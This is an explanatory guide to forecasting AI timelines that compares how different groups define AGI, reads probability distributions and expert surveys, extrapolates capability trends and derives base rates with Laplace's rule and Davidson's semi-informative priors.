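# How to form a calibrated view of AI timelines from trends, base rates and expert surveys

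## What an AI timeline is and why people disagree about it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Forecasters most often discuss the milestone of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats skilled people at most or all intellectual work, though their exact definitions differ. Governments, research funders and people choosing careers use timelines to judge how long they have to prepare.

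In late 2026, published AI timelines differ widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the panel's median forecast for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The 23-year gap exists partly because the two groups are forecasting different events and partly because they disagree about how AI will develop.

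### Different events under similar names

The AI Futures Project's "superhuman AI researcher" milestone concerns one profession in one kind of company. It is reached when an AI company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that can do much broader work. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI company could have the first for years before anyone could buy the second, so a forecaster could predict a much earlier date for the first without contradiction.

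The two forecasts are also based on different information. LEAP's experts answered in April and May 2026. The AI Futures Project revised its forecast in November, after METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. Unlike the LEAP forecast, the 2027 date assumes no deliberate slowdown.

The wording of a question can move a date by decades even within one survey. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 replies from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers' 50% date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for machines able to take over every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close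 together, and AI Impacts does not know why they are 56 years apart. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* offers two guesses about a similar gap in earlier answers. Respondents may picture people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines have become better at everything, or they may not have thought hard about the questions.

People also use "timelines" for many other events. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the time until a system with given abilities exists, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. Two dates are comparable only when they refer to the same event.

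### Disagreement about the same event

Forecasts still differ widely when their definitions are similar. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. That event is close to LEAP's AGI, for which the median LEAP expert reaches a 25% chance only in 2039. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, also concludes that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

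The real disagreement is easier to see when people forecast the same event. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Both estimated the chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20%, Kokotajlo above 50%. Neither thought this difference was huge, and for planning purposes they may be right. But Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A moderate difference in probability can become a gap of many years when each person names a single date.

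Much of the dispute is about what would happen after a company built a superhuman AI researcher. On the view that Zvi sets out, the company would use it to build better AI and would soon have systems that do all digital work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with long timelines usually reject this step because they expect outside obstacles to slow progress, such as the need to collect data in fields other than AI research. Tadepalli finds that plausible without claiming to have settled it. He argues more firmly that METR's findings shouldn't change anyone's mind about this step, because they concern the automation of AI research and not what happens afterwards.

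### Probabilities spread over dates

A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. A probability distribution is a fuller one, because it divides 100% of the probability among all possible dates and "never". Suppose a town is building a bridge, and at the end of 2026 a resident makes the following invented forecast of when it will open.

| Opening year | Chance of opening in that period | Chance of having opened by its end |
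|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 25% | 35% |
| 2029 | 15% | 50% |
| 2030–2034 | 40% (8% in each year) | 90% |
| After 2034, or never | 10% | – |

The mode is the most likely single year, here 2028, although the resident thinks it more likely than not that the bridge will still be closed when that year ends. The median is the end of 2029, when the chance that the bridge has opened reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the end of 2027, when that chance is 10%, to the end of 2034, when it is 90%. The tail after 2034 covers lawsuits, bankruptcies and the chance that the bridge is never finished. Because it may never be finished, the forecast has no average date, which is one reason forecasters quote medians.

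Forecasts of AI are lopsided, with an early peak and a long tail. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, though it gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. A newspaper could accurately have reported this forecast as "2028", "2030" or "perhaps not for 25 years". Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from this. One camp stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, while the other stresses that 10 to 20 years is more likely, and both statements are true on Ord's own distribution.

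Public statements about timelines differ in how much of the speaker's probability distribution they reveal. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026); in December 2025 he had spoken of five to ten years. He gave no probability either time, so we can't tell how likely he thinks it is that 2030 will pass without AGI. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was more precise, giving a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, absent any slowdown (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). That number is alarming, but it leaves a 2 in 3 chance that this doesn't happen within the year.

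### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, because a single outcome is compatible with almost any probability. Whether someone gives AGI a 10%, 40% or 90% chance of existing by the end of 2030, neither outcome would show that their forecast was poorly calibrated.

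A single result is still weak evidence about which forecaster is better. For simplicity, I treat Kokotajlo's probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 as exactly 50%, compared with Erdil's 20%. If the explosion happens, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome 2.5 times the probability Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given that outcome 1.6 times the probability Kokotajlo did (80% against 50%). An observer with no prior view of the two men should then lean somewhat towards the one who gave the actual outcome the higher probability.

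Small collections of forecasts are not much better. A calibrated person who says "70%" about ten unrelated events will usually see between five and nine of them happen, but someone whose 70% forecasts come true only half the time could easily see seven happen. With a hundred events, the two people are easy to tell apart, because the first will almost always see between 60 and 80 happen and the second will seldom see as many as 60.

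For that reason, tournaments measure forecasting skill on many questions with near deadlines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes the Metaculus Cup, in which hundreds of entrants predicted events due to resolve within the season, such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction. Calibration is only part of that skill. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a person who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no clue which days will be wet. Good forecasters also separate the events that will happen from those that will not. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that "superforecasters", people with the best records in such contests, did this 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

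AGI forecasts extend much further than 300 days, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. Forecasters can practise on shorter questions and apply the same habits to AGI, but nobody knows how well skill at forecasting months ahead transfers to forecasting decades ahead.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

Many measures of AI progress grow exponentially, meaning they multiply by the same factor over each equal period, whereas linear growth adds the same amount. People usually express an exponential rate as a doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. The three quantities in the table are invented, and all start at one hour.

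| Years elapsed | Adds 7 hours a year | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 4 months | Doublings so far in the 4-month case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 16 | 64 | 6 |
| 3 | 22 | 64 | 512 | 9 |

After one year the linear quantity and the fastest exponential one are equal, and two years later they differ by a factor of 23. On an ordinary chart, the last exponential value would be so large that all the earlier ones would look close to zero. Charts of AI progress therefore often use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor, so 1, 10 and 100 are equally spaced. The final column of the table rises evenly in this way. Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

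An extrapolation extends such a line beyond the data. With doubling time *d*, the value after time *t* is the starting value × 2^(*t*/*d*), and reaching a target takes *d* × log₂(target ÷ starting value). Going from 1 hour to 64 hours takes six doublings, which is two years at four months each and three years at six months each. If the right target turns out to be 128 hours, reaching it takes only one more doubling. A mistake about the doubling time is worse, because it changes the whole wait in proportion.

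METR reports an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the system completes with a given success rate. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extended a doubling time of 170 days and projected month-long tasks at 80% reliability in four years. That is about 8.6 doublings, or nearly 400-fold growth, so if a working month is 167 hours, the starting point was about 26 minutes. On that path, the horizon would have been roughly 1 hour 20 minutes in May 2026. METR's figure that month for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, cited by the Forecasting Research Institute, was 3 hours 6 minutes. The Redwood author had expressed little confidence in a four-year extrapolation, partly because growth in computing power might slow and partly because the trend might speed up.

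### Three kinds of evidence

The resident forecasting when the bridge will open could look up how often comparable bridges opened on time, measure how many metres of deck the builders lay each month, or ask the engineers. AI forecasters can likewise use base rates, trends and expert surveys, each of which lacks information that the others help supply.

A base rate is how often comparable events have happened. It gives forecasters a starting probability that doesn't depend on this month's news, and it guards against treating every exciting case as an exception. But there are no earlier cases of AGI to count, so forecasters must use looser comparisons, such as past technological upheavals or other long-standing research goals, and their estimates depend on which ones they consider comparable.

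Unlike base rates, trends show how fast AI is improving now, in numbers that anyone can check, but it's unclear from them how much AI must improve to reach a given ability. The AI Futures Project long used METR's time horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's software engineers. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that ability, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about whether the time-horizon curve should bend upwards.

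Experts can draw on information that trend charts leave out, such as unpublished results or a sense of which obstacles are serious. But as 80,000 Hours points out, a researcher can publish papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm and still be poor at judging trends across the whole field. General forecasting skill doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Experts also read the trend charts, so when a survey and an extrapolation agree, they are not fully independent evidence.

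### A worked example

We can apply all of this to a single question: what is the chance that AGI, as LEAP defines it, exists by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2050? The 2030 estimate depends heavily on current trends. By 2050 those trends will have had a quarter of a century to change or end, so base rates and the tail of the distribution matter more for that estimate.

The forecaster first defines the event precisely, then takes a starting probability from base rates. The next step is to examine the trend data, including what the charts measure, how far the trend can be extended, what might change it, and how much of a gain in test scores carries over into real work. The forecaster then considers expert opinion, weighted by the experts' track records, combines everything into one probability for each date, and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. Some of the numbers used are the forecaster's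 own unsourced assumptions. The forecaster should label them so that a reader who disagrees can replace them and see how much the answer changes.

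## Choosing the event to forecast

"When will AGI arrive?" is usable as a forecasting question only if people with opposite views of AI would agree on the answer once the deadline had passed. The question therefore needs a definition of AGI, a deadline, someone to judge the result, and a plain statement of any conditions.

### A forecast that nobody can score

Each autumn the investor Nathan Benaich publishes a review of AI that ends with forecasts for the coming year. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) contains nine forecasts. The last reads, in full, "AGI 2027," and is the only one that doesn't name an event. Another forecast is that Visa or Mastercard will make a rule about who pays when a customer disputes a purchase by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on the customer's behalf. Anyone can check that forecast against the card companies' published rules.

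State of AI Report (2026) promises forecasts with "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". "AGI 2027" has no threshold and no event that a grader could check. Its deadline is also unclear, because Benaich will grade the forecast in his 2027 edition, which will come out before the year ends if it appears in autumn as usual. His team had the same problem with its forecast that opposition to data centres would sway certain American elections in 2026, which it had to grade before the November vote.

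Benaich (2025), in *2025年人工智能现状报告*, a Chinese site's repost of the previous edition, acknowledged that AGI has no agreed definition and used the term for machines that could match humans. This definition doesn't specify which humans the machines must match, or at what. etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* (2026), an article from a Hong Kong news site, described the forecast as being about AI that surpasses broad human intelligence, which is a different claim.

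At the end of 2027, some people will say that AGI has arrived and others that it is far off. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that neither side could prove the other wrong. Lee also considers two defences of the forecast. The first is that it may be more of an anniversary declaration than a serious measurement. The second is that leaving AGI undefined might be honest, since the choice of definition largely decides the answer. I don't find the second defence convincing, because a forecaster who is unsure which definition to use can give a separate probability for each.

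One of Benaich's failed forecasts was much more useful. In 2025 he predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents, and that spending on AI-agent advertising would reach $5 billion. Agents started buying things, and the founder of one company reported about $1 billion a year in transactions. But Benaich's team found no evidence that either threshold had been met, so they graded the forecast a miss. As Lee notes, the 5% threshold let readers learn from the failure that agent shopping had begun but was still small.

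### The definitions in use

The table below gives the most common milestones in AI forecasts. The wording for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the report on AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general" and "first general" AI. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists criteria for both, and Longterm Wiki, a reference site, summarises those for "first general" AI. The entry for the automated coder follows Lee's short description.

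| Milestone | What has to be true | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (LEAP) | In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | No |
| High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
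| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | For every occupation, it is possible to build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people | Yes |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes a set of tests, including a 75th-percentile score on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school exam, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | No |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes as human in a two-hour conversation with hostile judges, can assemble a model car, and scores highly on tests of academic knowledge and programming | Yes |
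| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | AI can do an AI company's coding in place of people | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | An AI company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work | Not for the white-collar test |
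| Transformative AI (Toby Ord's version) | AI can cause changes on the scale of a civilisation, such as doubling the global rate of technological progress or making half of all people permanently unemployable | Not specified |

Small changes to these definitions can change whether a system counts as AGI. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute paraphrases LEAP's definition of AGI as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sounds harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional. Lee's summary keeps the 90th-percentile threshold but leaves out the requirement that the system meet it in every occupation. A system that could do 90% of all office tasks, but hardly any of a judge's, would count as AGI under Lee's summary but not under the survey's wording. A forecaster should therefore copy the definition from the question the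 panel answered.

LEAP's full wording also fixes the human standard at 2025 performance. If lawyers become twice as good by 2035 because they use AI, AGI is still judged against how lawyers performed in 2025.

No human would qualify as AGI under LEAP's definition, because nobody is among the best tenth of accountants, translators and software engineers at once. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Someone could reasonably expect AI to meet one definition many years before the other.

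The abbreviation HLMI has the same problem. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the report on a 2019 survey, uses it for both "high-level" and "human-level" machine intelligence. The human-level version requires machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks, rather than every task. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes plumbing and surgery. The median forecast for that version was 2030. A reader who compared it with AI Impacts' 2042 might think the two groups disagreed by twelve years about the same event.

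Metaculus's tests are easier to check than a claim about every occupation, but they are a weaker measure of whether a system can do people's jobs. One test, assembling a model car, requires robotics, which LEAP's AGI doesn't need, so Metaculus's first general AI could come later than LEAP's AGI. It could also come much earlier, since a system might pass all the tests and still be unable to act independently enough to replace workers, as Longterm Wiki notes.

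News reports often replace a specific milestone with the word "AGI". Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported in April that the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. According to Lee, the medians the group updated that month were for the automated coder, an AI that writes an AI company's software. Daniel Kokotajlo expected it in mid-2028 and Eli Lifland in mid-2030. Such an AI may be an important step towards AGI, but it doesn't have to be able to do other jobs.

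### How far the wording moves the date

The clearest evidence comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, a gap of 69 years between nearly equivalent milestones. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037.

Surveys in other years also found a gap. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected HLMI around 2061, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put the 50% date for full automation of labour 122 years away, or about 2138. In the December 2024 survey, the gap was still 56 years.

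Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For this to explain the gap, respondents would have to think a disruption both likely and long-lasting.
- Before the question on full automation, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named a job that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought difficulties to mind that the word "task" did not.
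- Respondents may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.
- They may have forecast when employers would use the machines, although both questions told them to consider only what was feasible.

A writer can take either 2047 or 2116 from the same survey and report it as the date when experts expect machines to outperform people. Forecasters can check their own views for the same inconsistency by answering the two questions on different days. If their probabilities for 2050 are far apart, they should look for a real difference between the milestones that justifies the gap, and revise one of the answers if they can't find any.

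Raising the threshold can make the event itself harder to achieve. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI would be able to automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and a 50% chance that within 50 years it would be able to automate 99% of them. Expectations have since moved earlier, but the 25-year gap is still a good reason to treat "most work" and "nearly all work" as separate milestones.

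A harder milestone doesn't always get a later date when different groups are surveyed. HLMI is harder than LEAP's AGI in most respects, since it includes physical work, covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI at 2042, eight years before the LEAP experts' median for AGI. The surveys had different respondents, questions and methods, so ranking published forecasts by the difficulty of their milestones won't reliably put their dates in order.

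### Ability, use and effect

An AI system may be able to do a job long before most employers use it for that job, and the effects on wages or economic growth may take longer still. AI Impacts' milestones concern only ability. Its 2023 survey counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not the lab would choose to, so a task can count as feasible before anyone has built the system. LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale at a limited price, but doesn't require anyone to buy it. Benaich's forecast of 5% of online sales was about use.

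Observer claimed that even if all AI progress stopped today, the effects of the AI already in use would take more than a decade to spread through institutions and labour markets. If so, a person could correctly forecast AGI for 2035 and still be badly wrong about unemployment in 2036.

Large effects could also come before AGI. LEAP's experts rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10. The median expert gave AGI no more than a 25% chance by 2039. An average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but the figures suggest that some experts think AI could matter as much as agriculture did without meeting every part of LEAP's definition of AGI.

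Which of these to forecast depends on what the forecast is for. A finance ministry planning for lost income-tax revenue needs a forecast of employment. A safety regulator may care most about what AI systems can do, since a system can be dangerous before many people use it.

The events that matter most are often hard to check. For example, people could argue for years about whether AI had passed one of Ord's thresholds, the point at which it could take over from humanity. The date of a more precise substitute, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, may depend on a few jobs that customers or the law reserve for humans, and those jobs have little to do with whether AI is dangerous. A reasonable compromise is to forecast a checkable event and separately estimate how long before or after it the important one will come.

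### Who decides, and when

The Metaculus question *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* accepts either a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. This is an important safeguard because developers have an interest in claiming success. Metaculus backdates the answer to the day someone first publicly described the system, even if the judges accept it much later.

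LEAP counts AGI as having arrived if more than half of its panellists agree that it exists. This avoids having to test a system in every occupation. But AGI might exist for some time before most panellists accept that it does, so a forecaster has to choose whether to predict when AGI will arrive or when the panel will recognise it.

Questions about a panel's future opinion are also easy to misread. An earlier LEAP question asked what share of panellists would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030, and the average answer for one was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a probability, then corrected its wording after critics explained the mistake in posts such as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A forecast share can be very different from a probability. For example, if every panellist were certain that 23% would choose that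 description, they would all give it no chance of winning a majority.

### Hidden conditions

Lifland and colleagues, whose 2027 date assumes no deliberate slowdown, call in the same post for developers to pause or slow down, so the possibility that they set aside is one that they are trying to bring about. Someone who wants the overall probability has to add it back:

P(event by a date) = P(no slowdown) × P(event by that date if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(event by that date if slowdown)

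As an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks a slowdown in AI has a 25% chance, and gives a milestone a 60% chance by some date without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. The overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. A government deciding whether to slow AI down should compare the 60% and the 20%, because it wants to know what difference its choice would make, while a student choosing a degree needs the overall 50%.

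LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI is instead conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, it can't arrive by 2050, so the second half of the formula is zero and the forecaster only has to multiply each conditional probability by 80%.

| AGI by | Probability if it arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
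| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

LEAP's figures imply that AGI more likely than not won't exist in 2050. The overall median is the date when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065. Assuming the probability rises evenly between those years, the overall median is around 2057 or 2058. The remaining 20% covers the cases where AGI arrives after 2100, AGI never arrives, or the panel never agrees that it has arrived.

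These results are approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are each medians across the panel and may come from different people. Imagine a panel of three:

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median panellist's overall chance is only 20%. With other invented answers, it would be above 40%. To get the exact figure for LEAP, someone would have to multiply each expert's own answers and then take the median. Until then, "about 40% by 2050" is a fair reading of the survey, but differences of a few percentage points from that figure aren't meaningful.

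### A checklist for a usable question

The answers below are for the running example, the chance that AGI exists by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2050. Where LEAP's question doesn't specify a detail, the answer is a choice made for this example.

1. What has to be true? A system meets the Forecasting Research Institute's full definition. If it falls short in even one mainly non-physical occupation, the answer is no.
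2. Does the question concern ability, use or effect? It concerns the ability of a product on sale within the cost limit. Nobody has to have bought it.
3. Which date counts? The date is the day when the qualifying system went on sale, even if the judges recognised it as AGI later.
4. Who decides? A majority of LEAP's panellists decide. If the panel no longer exists, three AI researchers whom the forecaster named in advance take its place.
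5. What conditions apply? There are none, so the probabilities must allow for deliberate slowdowns, wars, economic crises and the possibility that AGI never arrives.
6. Could two people who disagree about AI both accept the wording before they know the result? If one of them wants to change it, they should settle that before either gives a probability.

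## Starting from base rates

Once the question is fixed, the forecaster needs a starting probability. Someone who had heard nothing about AI since 1956, except that nobody has built AGI yet, could still estimate the chance of AGI in the next ten years from how long people have been trying and how long comparable projects take. That estimate is a good place to start, though it would make a poor final forecast.

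The starting point matters because evidence multiplies the odds. Suppose a trend is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. A forecaster who starts at 2.6%, or odds of about 1 to 37, should move to 10 to 37, which is 21%. One who starts at 12% should move to 58%. It is better to choose the starting point before studying the trend, because afterward it is hard to choose between 2.6% and 12% without thinking about which result you would prefer.

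### A formula for something that has never happened

The simplest base rate is the number of past successes divided by the number of attempts. For AGI that gives zero, which can't be right, because the same calculation would have given zero for every invention before it was first made.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this problem in the 18th century. He assumed that each attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first attempt every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The result is the rule of succession, which works as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the record began. After *n* real failures, there is one imagined success among *n* + 2 observations, so the next attempt's chance of success is 1/(*n* + 2).

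Two imagined observations imply that the first attempt was as likely as not to succeed. For a harder task, the forecaster can imagine one success and *F* − 1 failures. The first-year chance is then 1/*F*, and after *n* years without success the chance for the next year is 1/(*F* + *n*). The chance over several years follows in three steps:

1. The next year fails with probability (*F* + *n* − 1)/(*F* + *n*), and if it does, the year after fails with probability (*F* + *n*)/(*F* + *n* + 1).
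2. When these fractions are multiplied together, each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance that all of the next *m* years fail is (*F* + *n* − 1)/(*F* + *n* + *m* − 1).
3. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

P(success within *m* years) = *m*/(*F* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2026 the field will have had 70 years without AGI. Laplace's rule (*F* = 2) then gives a chance of 10/81, or about 12%, that AGI arrives in the following ten years. With *F* = 300, the chance is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

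Laplace's rule is a bad choice here. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the task had changed. The rule also gives odd results if AGI might be impossible. A forecaster who in 1956 saw a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, and otherwise followed Laplace, would now be about 95% sure that it was, because the rule made early success so likely. With *F* = 300, the 20% would have grown only to 24%.

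Seventy years of failure cut the yearly chance of AGI from 1/2 to 1/72 under Laplace's rule, but only from 1/300 to 1/370 when *F* is 300. Those failures are strong evidence against the view that AGI would be easy, but someone who already expected a long wait learns little from them. They are therefore weaker evidence that AGI is still far off than they seem. A very low forecast has to rest mainly on the belief that AGI looked extremely hard from the start.

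### Choosing the first-year chance

The forecast now depends on *F*. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to choose *F* using reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one being forecast. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

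A reference class rarely supplies a first-year chance directly, but it may suggest how often such projects succeed within some period. If a share *q* of them succeed within *T* years, rearranging the formula gives *F* = 1 + *T*(1 − *q*)/*q*. For example, if a quarter of hard computing problems gave way within 20 years, *F* would be 61. Davidson used four classes:

| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance | Relevance, in Davidson's view |
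|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Highest |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | If there are about ten, the method shouldn't predict that several will arrive within a decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weak |
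| Inventions that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Moderate |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year | About 1/170 | Lowest |

Mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data, since mathematicians keep good records of when each was posed and solved. But they are also the least relevant class, because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. The data for the most relevant class are incomplete: the list of eleven successes leaves out the projects that failed. Davidson allowed for this in his cautious estimate, which corresponds to a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years.

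He combined the classes by judgement into a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. As of 2020, the central value implied a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and the range implied 1.5% to 9%. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of research effort. The formula counts each year as one attempt, although about 22,400 people published AI research in 2019, compared with a handful in the 1950s.

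Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as an attempt, or "trial". He used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI needs. If it could take a hundred thousand researcher-years or a hundred million, it makes sense to treat each doubling of effort as about equally likely to produce AGI.

This gives a steadily growing field the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field more of them. Research effort in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. Each calendar year of AI research therefore counts as roughly two and a half ordinary research years, so in the formula the 64 years to 2020 become 160 and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. With *F* = 300, the chance is 40/499, or 8%, twice the calendar-year figure.

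Defining trials by computing power raises the estimate further. Each trial is then a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. The price of computation fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020. Davidson expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036 while spending rose, so there would be many trials in those 16 years.

The chance per trial was harder to set, and he averaged four methods. One starts from two biological quantities: the computation a human brain performs in two weeks, and the computation performed by all animal nervous systems over evolution. His colleagues estimate that it takes 20 tenfold increases to get from the first to the second. If there is a 20% chance that AGI needs even more than the second amount, and the remaining 80% is spread evenly, each tenfold increase gets 4%. Together, the four methods gave an 11% chance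 of AGI by 2036 if the largest project that year spent $100 million on computation, and 20% if it spent $100 billion. His central figure was 15%.

Davidson's final estimate combined all three ways of counting with a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that made AGI likely before 2020. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and only 20% by 2100. Other inputs he considered plausible gave between 1% and 18% for 2036.

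He also calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 would drop to 4.6% in his model. That figure is more relevant now, but it still uses the growth in researchers and computing that he expected in 2021.

### How much depends on the choices

The table below applies the formula to the ten years after 2026, counting calendar years from three starting points. The case for 2000 is that, on one rough estimate, a very large project could by then afford a computer with power comparable to a human brain's. The case for 5000 BC is that people have always tried to automate their work.

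| First-year chance | Start in 5000 BC | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.1% | 12% | 27% |
| 1/50 | 0.1% | 8% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 6% | 7% |
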